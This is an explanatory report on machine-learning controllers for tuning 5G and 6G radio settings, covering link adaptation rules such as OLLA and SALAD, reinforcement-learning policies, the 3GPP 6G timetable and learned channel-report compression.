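# Machine learning for tuning 6G radio settings, and the reliability of learned control

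## Radio settings, control loops and the state of 6G

Mobile networks connect phones and other devices to base stations by radio, and every connection depends on settings: how much data to pack into each transmission, how much power to use, where to point the beam, and how far to tilt the antenna. The fastest change a thousand times a second or more, and the slowest can stay the same for months. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that choose these settings, but learned controllers are now replacing some of those rules. A learned controller is a model, trained on data or by trial and error, that picks a radio setting or makes a prediction used to choose it. The companies designing 6G, the successor to 5G, plan to use such controllers more widely.

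How far an operator can rely on learned control depends heavily on which setting it adjusts. A poor choice of data rate delays one phone by a few milliseconds, while a poor choice of antenna tilt can leave part of a town with bad coverage until somebody notices. Nobody runs a commercial 6G network yet, so the evidence on learned control is indirect and comes from 5G networks, testbeds (real radio equipment under controlled conditions) and simulators.

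The base stations and their control software make up the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects devices to the core network, which checks subscriptions and routes traffic to and from the internet. The air interface is the set of signals and procedures that a device and a base station use to communicate by radio.

### One packet on its way to a phone

Before a base station sends a packet to a phone, it needs information about the condition of the radio path. It therefore transmits reference signals, which are patterns that the phone already has. The phone compares what it receives with those patterns to work out how the path has weakened and scattered the signal, and how much interference and noise it is picking up. The most useful single figure is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the strength of the wanted signal relative to everything else received, in decibels.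 At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 10 dB the wanted signal is ten times as strong, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as strong. Much of the interference comes from neighbouring cells using the same frequencies, so a setting in one cell can hurt users in another.

The device then reports its measurements of how the path changes a signal, called channel state information (CSI). A 5G report typically contains a quality number from 0 to 15 for the highest data rate the device expects to decode with at most a 10% chance of failure. It also includes advice on how many parallel streams the path can carry and how to aim them. The report is always slightly old. In five milliseconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 centimetres, which is more than one and a half wavelengths at 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency. Reflections can add up quite differently after a move of only half a wavelength.

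The base station uses this stale and rather coarse report to pick a modulation and coding scheme (MCS), the numbered setting that fixes how many data bits each transmission carries and how much error protection it has. Modulation determines how many bits each radio symbol carries, from two to eight in the most common 5G tables. Coding adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair errors. The settings range from about 0.23 useful bits per symbol at the most robust to about 7.4 at the fastest. Choosing the MCS to suit current conditions is called link adaptation.

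The theoretical maximum spectral efficiency (data delivered per second per hertz of spectrum) for a single stream is log₂(1 + SINR), where the SINR is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels. An SINR of 10 dB is a ratio of 10, so the maximum is log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits per second per hertz, and a 100 MHz channel could carry at most about 346 megabits per second. Throughput, the data actually delivered per second to a user or by a cell, is lower because reference signals and control messages take up part of the channel and users share the rest.

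Below the ceiling, choosing an MCS means trading more bits per block against a higher chance of failure. For example, an MCS that carries 1,000 bits and fails 10% of the time delivers an average of 900 bits per attempt. One that carries 1,300 bits but fails 40% of the time delivers 780, and one that carries 700 bits and almost never fails delivers just under 700. The share of blocks that the receiver fails to decode is the block error rate (BLER). A BLER of zero is a poor goal because, as in this example, accepting some failures can deliver more data. Operators conventionally aim for about 10%, which the base station maintains by slightly adjusting its SINR estimate after each success or failure. This rule is called outer-loop link adaptation, and any learned replacement has to beat it.

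The base station also picks a beam, using many small antennas fed at slightly different phases to concentrate energy in one direction. To find the direction, a 5G base station sweeps through a set of broad beams, up to 8 in the usual mid-band frequencies and up to 64 in the very high ones. The device reports which beam it receives best, and the base station then refines the direction using more detailed reports.

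The base station then sends the packet with a short control message that specifies the MCS. The device decodes the data, runs a checksum and returns an acknowledgement or a failure notice. After a failure, the base station retransmits, usually with different redundant bits, and the device combines the new copy with the damaged one it has kept. The exchange takes a few milliseconds. If several attempts fail, a slower protocol higher in the protocol stack has to recover the packet, and the user may notice the delay.

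That acknowledgement closes the control loop. It carries one bit, and a success does not show whether a faster MCS would also have worked. But a busy cell collects thousands of these bits every second, which makes link adaptation an attractive use of machine learning to try.

### Prediction and trial and error

A model can learn such a task in two main ways. In supervised prediction, engineers fit it to past examples with known answers, such as channel measurements paired with the SINR five milliseconds later. In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller learns from rewards instead of known answers. It observes a *state* (such as recent reports and acknowledgements), takes an *action* (an MCS), and receives a *reward*, a number such as the bits delivered, with zero for a failed block. Its *policy* is the mapping from states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest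 expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Engineers can train a predictor on logs without touching the network, and can check each prediction against what then happened. An RL controller learns only about actions that have been tried, so it must either experiment, which can worsen service for users if the network is live, or depend on a simulator or sufficiently varied logs. Its actions also affect which data it collects, so a controller that always picks a cautious MCS gathers hardly any data on more aggressive ones.

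### The main settings

The table lists the settings that recur in work on learned control. The figures are orders of magnitude for 5G, and operators differ.

| Setting | How often it changes | Whom a bad value affects | When the result shows | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS | Every transmission, about every 0.5–1 ms | One device | A few milliseconds | The conventional link adaptation rule, or a lower MCS |
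| Channel reports (content and frequency) | Reports every few to hundreds of milliseconds; their format far less often | One device, in every choice that rests on the report | Milliseconds to seconds | The standard 5G report format |
| Beam | Milliseconds to seconds, faster for moving users | One device, plus some interference for others | Milliseconds | A broader beam, or a fresh sweep |
| Transmit power | Device: milliseconds. Cell: hours or longer | One device, or a whole cell; neighbours through interference | Milliseconds for the link, minutes or more for neighbours | The standard power-control formula; the planned cell power |
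| Antenna tilt | Days to months | Everyone in the cell and near its borders | Hours to days | The last tilt known to work |
| Reselection and handover thresholds | Hours to months | Devices near cell borders, possibly hundreds | Minutes to days | The operator's planned values |
| Cell sleep | Minutes to hours | Everyone the cell was serving | Seconds for lost coverage, longer for congestion | Keep the cell on |

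Reselection and handover both move a device from one cell to another. In reselection, an idle device chooses the new cell using thresholds that the network broadcasts. In handover, the network moves a device with an active connection. Cell sleep saves energy by switching off a cell's radio when traffic is low.

The settings in this table that affect more of the network get slower feedback, and this matters more for reliability than the choice of learning method. A controller that picks an MCS every half millisecond can make 2,000 choices in a second and see the outcome of each almost at once. A controller that changes a tilt once a day gets only 365 trials a year. Holidays, roadworks and new buildings make the result of each trial harder to interpret, and every bad trial affects the whole cell. Trial and error in the field is therefore at least conceivable for the MCS but close to unworkable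 for tilt, where designers have to rely on simulators or on cautious changes to a known plan.

The defaults also differ in quality. Falling back to a lower MCS reduces speed slightly. Keeping a cell awake protects coverage but wastes electricity, so a controller that is overruled too often saves nothing. Returning to an old tilt may open a coverage gap if the neighbours' tilts have changed since, because the old tilt was safe only in combination with theirs.

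### Where the control software runs

A base station consists of a radio unit at the antenna and processing equipment behind it. 5G networks often split the processing between a distributed unit, for work that must happen within about a millisecond, and a centralised unit, for slower tasks. The scheduler, the software that assigns each user spectrum and an MCS, runs in the distributed unit.

6G will keep this layout. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for 4G, 5G and 6G in numbered releases, has settled on two base station designs, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*. One is a single unit, and the other has the same kind of split between distributed and centralised units. In June 2026, 3GPP had not yet decided which functions go in which unit. A second body, the O-RAN Alliance, specifies interfaces that let an operator combine RAN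 parts from different suppliers, an approach known as Open RAN.

Open RAN gives third-party control software a place to run. Applications called xApps act within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while slower ones called rApps run in the operator's management system. Neither can choose an MCS for each packet, because the packet is sent before even an xApp can react. A learned MCS controller therefore has to run inside the base station's own software, which the supplier usually controls. An xApp can still influence a link indirectly, for example by moving a device to another cell. rApps are suited to adjusting tilt, thresholds and cell sleep.

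3GPP and O-RAN have agreed how to divide the work on 6G. Ericsson reports that 3GPP remains responsible for the entire air interface, while O-RAN specifies the connection between the radio unit and processing equipment and continues its work on automation. O-RAN began its technical work on 6G in February 2026 and may run three to six months behind 3GPP.

### The 6G timetable

3GPP first studies a technology and then writes binding specifications for it. Its current Release 20 covers both studies and specifications for improvements to 5G, called 5G-Advanced, but only studies for 6G (3GPP, 2026). The first 6G specifications will come in Release 21, whose dates 3GPP fixed at its plenary meetings in Singapore in June 2026. According to Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026), 3GPP is due to approve the formal work item on 6G radio in March 2027, freeze the physical layer's functions in September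 2028 and the protocols in December 2028, and make the final freeze of the message formats in March 2029.

One study finished in June 2026, when the plenary approved its report on deployment scenarios and requirements. The main technical study goes to the plenary for information at its 115th meeting and for approval at its 116th, according to Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN study approved* (2026). Those meetings are in March and June 2027, so the work item is due for approval about three months before the study that informs it formally closes.

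Forecasts for the start of commercial 6G service range from 2029 to 2032. In March 2026 Qualcomm (2026) and a group of partners committed to pre-commercial devices and networks in 2028 and a first commercial rollout from 2029. Ericsson expects the first commercial systems in 2030. *Telia trials 6G with Ericsson* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports on an outdoor trial in Sweden that started ahead of any standard, and gives 2030 to 2032 for the rollout. Message formats will stay open until March 2029, so a rollout that year would leave manufacturers only months to finish and certify products, and 2030 looks like the safer assumption. Anything labelled 6G before then, including whatever US operators show at the 2028 Olympics, will run on unfinished specifications.

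The technical direction is clearer than the launch date. According to Qualcomm, 3GPP has worked on the principle of keeping proven 5G technologies and extending them only for a demonstrable, measurable gain. It has therefore kept the 5G waveforms (the way a transmission spreads over many narrow frequencies), the modulation patterns, the error-correcting codes and the division of time into slots. The additions are more modest: up to 400 MHz of bandwidth around 7 GHz, compared with a maximum of 100 MHz in 5G's mid-band channels, and two parallel uplink streams with a waveform that 5G limited to one. Writing in *Building the 6G standard* on 29 October, Montojo (2026) still described 5G technologies as the established foundation, with attention turning to specific enhancements.

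These agreements were reached within a study, so they are not yet binding and can still change. Ofinno's *The 7 GHz Bandwidth Deal* (2026) recounts how a working group declared an agreement on channel bandwidth at 7 GHz in February 2026, other participants challenged it, and the March plenary came close to a formal vote before finding a compromise. Under that compromise, 400 MHz is optional for devices in the downlink and deferred to a later release in the uplink.

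3GPP scheduled working-group meetings in Calgary from 16 November 2026, and its next plenary opens in Boston on 7 December, so as of 5 December the plenary has made no decisions in either month. The migration from 5G remains unsettled. Operators would prefer to let both generations share one carrier, with the base station dividing it from moment to moment. But on 1 December their alliance, NGMN, announced that equipment suppliers had not given it enough evidence of how this would perform on radios already in the field, according to IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* (2026). The outcome will affect learned control because one scheduler would have to serve both 5G and 6G devices on a shared carrier, and a base station upgraded to 6G by software would have to run any new model on its old processors.

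### What "AI-native" means, and why 5G evidence counts

3GPP plans for 6G to be able to work without learned models, although companies often describe it as "AI-native". 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), written for a February meeting of the working group on radio performance, reproduces the study's objective on AI. The groups are to build on the 5G framework for AI where appropriate, look for uses with a compelling trade-off between performance and complexity, and work out common procedures for collecting data and managing models throughout their life. The objective also requires that 6G "can also operate without AI/ML". In practice, then, "AI-native" means that the standard will support learned functions, for example with signalling to gather training data or to switch a model on and off, and that a conventional method will exist alongside them.

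The working group agreed to give priority to uses of AI that improve on their non-AI counterparts, and it counts reduced signalling as an improvement. Opinions on individual proposals differ widely. One proposal would have a model in the base station correct the distortion that a phone's amplifier adds to its signal. Six companies favoured it, and four of them provided numerical results. Another six were neutral or wanted more study, and one was against.

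The models under discussion are also tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. The group suggested a threshold of about one million parameters between "simple" and "complex" models, as an example for further study. Samsung proposed ruling out models much beyond 10 megabytes, or 10 million arithmetic operations, as infeasible for a handheld device that must respond within 10 milliseconds.

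In March 2026 the plenary divided the uses that cut across its working groups. According to Ofinno, one group leads on predicting signal measurements, another on predicting when a device will need to change cell, and a third on radio resource management, including adapting how often a device takes measurements. The place of AI in the core network is less settled. Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, reported in October that 3GPP was still studying whether to build AI into existing network functions, give it a separate domain or adopt a design based on agents.

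Much of the tuning in the table needs no new standard. 3GPP specifies how a base station tells a device which MCS to expect, but the supplier decides how the base station chooses that MCS. The supplier also decides the policy for adjusting tilt or putting a cell to sleep. A supplier can therefore put a learned scheduler into a 5G network today, and several results in later sections come from suppliers doing this. Standards are essential when the device and network must agree, such as when a model in the phone compresses a channel report that a model in the base station has to decode.

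The main reason to take 5G evidence seriously is that a 6G base station will go through the same cycle of measurement, report, MCS selection and acknowledgement, with closely related codes and modulation and an AI framework that starts from the 5G one. If a learned controller fails in 5G because its reports are stale or its training cells were unrepresentative, nothing in the 6G design so far removes the cause.

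A percentage gain measured on a 5G carrier may grow or shrink on 6G, so engineers will have to measure it again on 6G equipment. At 7 GHz the wavelength is half that at 3.5 GHz, so for a user moving at the same speed the channel changes twice as fast and a channel report goes out of date in half the time. 3GPP is also studying longer gaps between some of the signals that devices use to find and connect to a base station, so that parts of the station's radio can sleep in between. Ericsson expects this to save significant energy, but it could also leave a controller with fewer fresh measurements.

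## Setting the data rate with a fixed rule or a learned policy

Researchers usually compare a learned MCS controller with outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), the rule that mobile networks have used since 3G. For each device, OLLA keeps one correction, in decibels, to the SINR implied by the device's last channel report. The rule fits in a few lines of code. A published gain of 10% or 70% is relative to one particular version of OLLA, so it means little unless the reader knows how OLLA works and how well the researchers tuned it.

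### How OLLA chooses an MCS

The base station converts the latest channel report into an SINR, adds the correction, known as the offset, and looks up the sum in a table. Engineers compute this table beforehand by simulating each MCS over a simple noisy channel. It lists the BLER to expect at each SINR, and the base station picks the fastest MCS whose expected BLER does not exceed the target, τ. When the device answers, the base station moves the offset Δ:

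- after a failure, Δ falls by Δ_NACK
- after a success, Δ rises by Δ_ACK = τ/(1−τ) · Δ_NACK

Engineers call the failure notice a NACK and the acknowledgement an ACK. *SALAD* (Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 dB as the usual default for Δ_NACK. With τ = 0.1, each success then adds 0.11 dB.

The uneven steps hold the BLER at its target. If a share p of blocks fails, the offset moves on average by (1−p)·Δ_ACK − p·Δ_NACK per block, which is zero exactly when p = τ. If more blocks fail, the offset drifts down and the base station picks more cautious settings; if fewer fail, it drifts up. This works even if the table or the channel report is somewhat wrong. If a phone's chip overstates its SINR by 2 dB, the offset settles 2 dB lower.

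The drawback is slow recovery. Suppose a lorry briefly blocks the path and a run of failures lowers the offset by 6 dB. Once the lorry has gone, recovering those 6 dB takes about 54 successes if no new channel report arrives, and each further failure adds another nine. Those 54 successes take about a twentieth of a second on a busy link that sends a block every millisecond, but more than a second on a link that sends one every 20 milliseconds.

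Late feedback makes OLLA lower its offset too far. When the channel worsens, the base station keeps sending at the old MCS until the first failure notice arrives, by which time it has sent several more blocks. With five blocks in flight, OLLA can subtract 5 dB for a channel that lost only 2 dB, and recovering the extra 3 dB takes 27 successes. The base station can then count the same loss twice when a new channel report arrives. In a simulation by Wiesmayr and colleagues, the signal dropped by 10 dB, OLLA lowered its offset, and a report that arrived about 0.3 seconds later lowered the SINR estimate again.

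### Why no single step size suits every channel

Enlarging both steps speeds up recovery. With Δ_NACK = 2 dB, recovering 6 dB takes 27 successes instead of 54. But the offset never stops moving, even on a steady channel, and larger steps make it swing more widely around the right value. OLLA is a form of stochastic approximation, a method of solving an equation from noisy observations, and this tradeoff between convergence speed and leftover fluctuation is a known result for constant steps. Steps that shrink over time would remove the fluctuation if the channel never changed, but a handheld phone's channel does change.

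You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulation to Reality*, saw the effect on a 4G testbed built from software-defined radios. With the device standing still, they tried steps of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 after each success, and the smallest gave the highest throughput. They then kept that step for their tests with a moving device. If the steps are in decibels, as is usual, recovering 6 dB takes 6,000 successes, or at least six seconds at the testbed's rate of one transmission per millisecond. Their learned controller beat OLLA by about 70% with the device moving, but this is weak evidence that it would beat an OLLA tuned for movement.

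OLLA can choose a lower data rate than necessary even when a phone never moves. *Improving 5G AI-RAN MCS Selection by Predicting Retransmissions* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a stationary phone in plain view of the antenna. OLLA spent 84% of the time below MCS 18, even though MCS 18 had a median BLER of 8.6%, within the 10% target. One reason is that neighbouring settings are roughly 1 dB apart in SINR, so with a 1 dB step a single failure often lowers the MCS by a whole setting, and it takes about nine successes to move back up.

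### A policy trained on the lifetime of a packet

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Ericsson replace both the table and the offset with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. An episode covers the lifetime of one packet, from the first transmission until the device decodes the packet or the base station stops after five attempts. Each attempt is one step, with its own state, MCS and reward.

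The state includes far more information than OLLA uses. Some of it changes slowly and describes the surroundings: the carrier frequency, bandwidth, power and antenna type of the serving cell and its strongest neighbours, and the type of device. The rest changes from packet to packet and includes recent channel reports, received signal strength, past MCS choices and their outcomes, the amount of data waiting, and the number of attempts so far. A past success enters as +1 and a failure as −1, and both shrink steadily to zero as they age, whereas OLLA gives an offset adjustment made a second ago the same weight as one made just now.

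The network has six hidden layers of 256 neurons and more than 330,000 weights. Each of its 28 outputs estimates the total reward that would follow from choosing a particular MCS, and the base station uses the MCS with the highest estimate. Training for the main results used about 3 billion samples from a simulator, and the tests were also simulated.

The reward for attempt n is

- SE_n if the attempt succeeds
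- −α·n if it fails

SE_n is the spectral efficiency achieved, counting the radio resources used in all attempts so far. A packet that would score 4.0 on the first attempt therefore scores 2.0 on the second if both attempts use the same amount of spectrum. The weight α sets how heavily failures count.

A packet with only one attempt shows what α does. Suppose a faster setting has an efficiency of 4.0 and succeeds 75% of the time, while a slower one has an efficiency of 3.0 and succeeds 95% of the time. The expected rewards are

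- faster: 0.75 × 4.0 − 0.25α = 3.00 − 0.25α
- slower: 0.95 × 3.0 − 0.05α = 2.85 − 0.05α

The policy prefers the faster setting until α exceeds 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

Retransmissions change that threshold a lot. If a second attempt always succeeds, because the device combines both copies, and uses as much spectrum as the first, a packet that fails once still counts for half its efficiency. Before the penalty, and without discounting later rewards, the faster setting is worth 0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 3.5 and the slower one 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 2.925. The policy now chooses the faster setting until α exceeds about 2.9. The same α can therefore produce quite different error rates, depending on how well retransmissions work.

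### What happened when failures cost nothing

Demirel and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in α (0, 0.5 or 2) and tested them in five simulated scenarios.

At α = 0 the policy packed more bits into a block than the channel could carry in a single transmission and relied on retransmissions to deliver them. This gave the highest spectral efficiency of the three policies in every scenario, about 40% above OLLA for fast-moving users. But the BLER rose to double-digit percentages and throughput suffered, falling below OLLA's in the single-user test.

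Efficiency and throughput can diverge like this because throughput depends on the total time taken to deliver a packet. SE_n counts the spectrum a retransmission uses but not the wait. Training maximised the reward as the designers had written it, but that reward was mis-specified because it left out delay.

At α = 2 the policy chose settings that were too cautious. They kept BLER in the low single digits but lowered both throughput and spectral efficiency, and the efficiency gain for fast-moving users shrank to about 15%. Throughput was highest at α = 0.5, the value the researchers used for their main results. The reward contains no measure of delay. The penalty on failures is a rough substitute, and the researchers chose its size by comparing three values.

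An operator using OLLA chooses the BLER and accepts the resulting throughput, whereas a designer using Ericsson's reward chooses α and learns the BLER afterwards. Demirel and colleagues acknowledge that their policy has "no explicit access to or control over BLER" in training or in use. In the one-attempt example, a policy trained with α = 0.5 would take the faster setting and fail a quarter of the time, while OLLA with a 10% target would take the slower one. A file download can tolerate that failure rate, but a remote-controlled machine may not, because every failure adds milliseconds of delay. An operator who has promised a limit cannot set it by adjusting α.

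You et al. also saw the danger of a controller blindly choosing high settings, and designed their reward to discourage it in a similar way. They divide the reward for a success by the number of transmissions and increase the penalty for a failure as that number grows. In the moving test, their controller ran at a BLER of 14%, against 10% for OLLA, so this reward did not keep the BLER at a chosen target either.

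A learned policy can be trained to meet a target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LOLLA*, keep the lookup table and let a small network choose the offset. They subtract a penalty λ for each failure and adjust λ after every round of training:

λ ← λ + η · (measured BLER − target BLER)

Here η is a small constant, and λ cannot fall below zero. Too many failures raise the penalty and too few lower it, much as OLLA adjusts its offset. In a simulated uplink, where the device sends and the base station receives, updating λ this way gave a BLER of 9.0% for a target of 9.1%. With λ fixed at 0.25, the BLER was 11.7%.

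However, this correction stops when training stops. When Wang and colleagues ran the finished policy on a line-of-sight channel not used in training, 27.0% of blocks failed, even though the recent BLER was one of the policy's inputs. OLLA stayed at 9.7% on the same channel because it keeps correcting as it runs.

A target for the average BLER can also hide large differences between users. The penalty for a failure, λ, is the same on every link, but the reward for a success is larger on a good link, so the policy takes more risks there. One policy that Wang and colleagues trained for an average BLER of 5% had a BLER of 1–2% at middling signal levels and about 10% at the highest. Ericsson's α is also the same on every link, so it probably has a similar effect.

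### SALAD, a rule that adapts its own step

SALAD, developed by Wiesmayr and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, aims for OLLA's steady BLER without its fixed step. It needs no training in advance. Like OLLA, it keeps one SINR estimate per device and a table of expected BLERs, but each update depends on how unexpected the result was:

SINR estimate ← SINR estimate + (ε/s) · (B − N)

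B is the BLER that the table predicts for the MCS just used, and N is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. The constant ε sets the overall speed of the updates, and s describes how gradually that MCS goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding as the SINR rises. The formula comes from gradient descent on a standard measure of prediction error.

With ε = 1 and s = 0.5, a block with a predicted BLER of 10% raises the estimate by 0.2 dB if it succeeds and lowers it by 1.8 dB if it fails, much like OLLA. The two methods differ when the base station tries an MCS with a high predicted BLER. At 99%, a failure lowers the estimate by only 0.02 dB, but a success raises it by 1.98 dB. OLLA with its default step would need about 18 successes to raise the estimate that much.

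SALAD makes such attempts on purpose. It compares its last 15 predictions with the outcomes, and if there were clearly fewer failures than predicted, the SINR estimate is probably too low. The base station then sends some blocks, 15% by default, at a very high MCS. Each of these probes wastes a block if the estimate was right, so a second loop limits the waste. It adds up the difference between the target BLER and the actual failures over the whole connection, and lowers the current target when there have been too many failures. Unlike Ericsson's α and Wang's λ, this correction works during operation.

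The main test took place over the air in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. A commercial phone received data from a 5G radio unit with four antennas. A turntable moved an absorbing panel in and out of the path once every eight seconds, so each algorithm faced the same changes in the channel. The researchers switched off channel reports because they were unreliable in this setup. This left OLLA with only acknowledgements to work from, though in an ordinary network it would have had the reports as well.

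SALAD ran with one set of parameters against OLLA with Δ_NACK set to 0.5, 1 and 2 dB. It beat the default 1 dB version by 14.4% at about 100 Mbit/s and by 8.8% at 10 Mbit/s. At 1 Mbit/s, SALAD and all three OLLA versions performed about equally. The 0.5 dB version matched SALAD at the two higher rates but missed the BLER target at 1 Mbit/s, where acknowledgements arrive too rarely for small steps to keep up. SALAD's advantage is that it does not need retuning when traffic changes, so an operator who already knows the right step for a link would gain little from it.

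The paper's headline figure of up to 15% also needs careful reading, because the researchers multiplied the throughput of first attempts by the spectral efficiency of the chosen MCS. The 14.4% is a gain in this product, so if both factors rose equally, each rose by about 7%.

*ARIADNE* (Tsampazi, Santhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate simulation of three moving users in a street, in which SALAD's spectral efficiency was about 11% below OLLA's. The simulation used default parameters, and the paper notes that SALAD may have needed tuning for this scenario. The error rates also suggest this, since OLLA ran at a BLER of 4.1% and SALAD at 4.9%, both far below the usual 10% target. Still, the result weakens the claim that one set of parameters works everywhere.

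### How large a policy does the task need?

The table compares reported gains over OLLA. Each row comes from a different setup, so the sizes of the gains cannot be ranked.

| Source | Controller | Evidence | Gain over OLLA | BLER, controller vs OLLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesmayr and colleagues | SALAD: an adaptive rule, no training | 5G testbed | Up to 14.4% in throughput × efficiency | Both near 10% |
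| Aghayev and colleagues | Decision trees that adjust OLLA's choice | 5G testbed | 45.2% in throughput | About equal |
| You and colleagues | Small recurrent network | 4G testbed | About 70% in throughput, moving device | 14% vs 10% |
| Tsampazi and colleagues | Two layers of 64 neurons | Simulator | About 11% in spectral efficiency | 10.0% vs 4.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two layers of 64 neurons | Simulator, uplink | 46% in throughput at about 30 km/h | About 9% vs 10% |
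| Demirel and colleagues | Six layers of 256 neurons | Simulator | About 10% in throughput with constant traffic | Depends on α |

The largest network in the table does not have the largest gain, and some of the differences in gain have little to do with learning. In the comparison by Tsampazi and colleagues, the learned policy's transmissions failed more than twice as often as OLLA's. If OLLA had also run at a 10% failure rate, it would have chosen faster settings, and part of the learned policy's 11% gain might have disappeared.

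Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the source of the gain because they tested their policy with some inputs removed. When the neural network computed its offset only from recent MCS choices, their outcomes and the running BLER, it delivered 185 Mbit/s, compared with 171 for OLLA, an 8% gain from using roughly the same information better. Adding signal measurements, including simple statistics on how the channel varied across frequency and time, raised throughput to 254 Mbit/s. Most of the improvement therefore came from better inputs to a network with only about 5,000 weights. The base station takes these measurements itself in the uplink, but in the downlink it would depend on the device's reports, which are coarser and arrive later.

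Their simulated channel was also unusually harsh. The average signal level jumped to a random value between −5 and 25 dB in about 30% of slots. When the researchers held the level fixed and trained a policy for that case, its throughput was comparable to OLLA's. Much of the 46% therefore probably reflects sudden jumps that few real users experience.

Aghayev and colleagues kept the existing rule and added a small model. Every 10 milliseconds, the model uses five recent values of the failure rate to predict whether any new block will fail in the next 10 milliseconds. If the predicted chance of a failure is at least 90%, the base station lowers OLLA's MCS by one; if it is at most 10%, the base station raises the MCS by one. Otherwise, the base station keeps OLLA's choice. The prediction takes 5.5 microseconds. The researchers trained the model on recordings from one phone carried around their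 laboratory, and the 45.2% gain comes from the same testbed, so it needs confirming elsewhere. Adding the model to SALAD raised throughput by 14.4% and cut the BLER by more than a quarter, so SALAD had also left capacity unused.

Given these results, the large policy needs to do more than beat OLLA at one fixed step size, because an untrained rule and some very small models also do that. Where OLLA already performs well, there is little room for improvement. In Ericsson's test with a single user and constant traffic, the large policy raised throughput by between 2% and 5.5%. Its computing needs also matter because the neural network has to run inside the base station, although Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025) have compressed a similar policy to a few thousand weights in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*.

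The strongest case for a policy with many inputs is traffic that comes in short bursts. The smallest bursts in Ericsson's simulations hold about 20 kilobytes, which take 1.6 milliseconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. The first acknowledgement takes a few milliseconds to return, so the burst is over before OLLA or SALAD can use it to adjust. Both must rely on the last channel report and any estimate left from earlier traffic. A policy that also uses the type of device, the neighbouring cells and the age of each measurement could choose a better rate from the first block. Demirel and colleagues compared their policy with OLLA and other learned policies. Running SALAD on the same bursts, at the same BLER, would show how much of the gain requires a large network.

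## Learned channel reports and beam choice

A learned MCS controller runs inside the base station and requires no changes to the phone. Channel reports and beam choice need more cooperation, because the phone makes the measurements and the base station acts on them. A learned model for either task changes what the phone measures or sends, so both the phone and the base station have to support it. The benefit could be considerable, since most of the gain in the simulations by Wang and colleagues came from better channel measurements.

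### Compressing a channel report

A base station aims each data stream by giving every antenna its own signal strength and phase. Engineers call this set of weights a precoder. The best precoder depends on the radio path, and it varies across the channel's bandwidth because reflections affect each frequency differently. If uplink and downlink share a frequency, the base station can often work out the precoder from signals the device sends. Otherwise the device has to compute and report it.

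A 5G device does this with a codebook, a standard list of precoders or of building blocks for them, and sends the numbers of the entries it has picked. Learned compression replaces the codebook with two neural networks. An encoder in the device squeezes the precoders into a short string of bits, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs them. Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, tested this over the air with a Nokia base station and a Qualcomm device. Every 10 milliseconds, the two went through these steps:

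1. The device measures the reference signals and computes precoders for four streams in each of 70 slices of a 100 MHz channel.
2. The encoder takes one stream and 14 slices at a time. With 8 antennas and two 16-bit numbers per weight, that is 8 × 14 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 bits.
3. The encoder turns this block into 64 numbers, and the device rounds each of them to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The block now has 128 bits.
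4. The device sends 20 such blocks, or 2,560 bits, with a label that identifies the encoder.
5. The base station converts the bits back into 64 numbers per block, and the decoder reconstructs the precoders from them.

Without compression, the report would take 71,680 bits, 28 times as many as with compression. One device would use 7.2 megabits per second of uplink capacity for its reports, instead of about 0.26. But 5G devices do not send uncompressed precoders, so the factor of 28 overstates the practical saving. A fairer test compares the accuracy of the learned report with that of a codebook report of the same length.

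The usual measure of accuracy is the squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS), which Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, define as

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² · ‖w‖²)

Here w is the true precoder and w̃ is the reconstructed one. The term w̃ᴴw multiplies each weight in w by the conjugate of the matching weight in w̃ and adds up the products. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the precoder's overall size, which does not affect where the beam points. With two antennas and a true precoder of (1, 1), a reconstruction of (2, 2) scores 1, (1, 0) scores 0.5 because it uses only one of the antennas, and (1, −1) scores 0. For a single stream to a device with one antenna, the score is the received power as a share of the best possible, so a score of 0.5 means a loss of 3 dB and 0.8 means a loss of about 1 dB. With several streams,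 errors also make the streams interfere with each other.

In the Nokia and Qualcomm test, one encoder and the decoder trained for it scored 0.976 on the strongest stream and 0.643 on the weakest. The strongest stream mostly follows the direct path, which is easy to describe in a few bits, while the weaker ones depend on complicated reflections. In a 3GPP working document from 2026, Futurewei reports that similarity rose from 0.62 with 64 bits per stream to 0.72 with 128. Rounding the encoder's numbers in groups of four, instead of one at a time, raised both scores by about 4% without using more bits.

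Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* reports that a single-layer encoder achieved about 18% higher similarity than an extended version of 5G's detailed codebook with reports of equal length. The encoder needed 82–84% less computation than a seven-layer encoder and was 3.5–7.2% less accurate, an attractive tradeoff for a battery-powered device.

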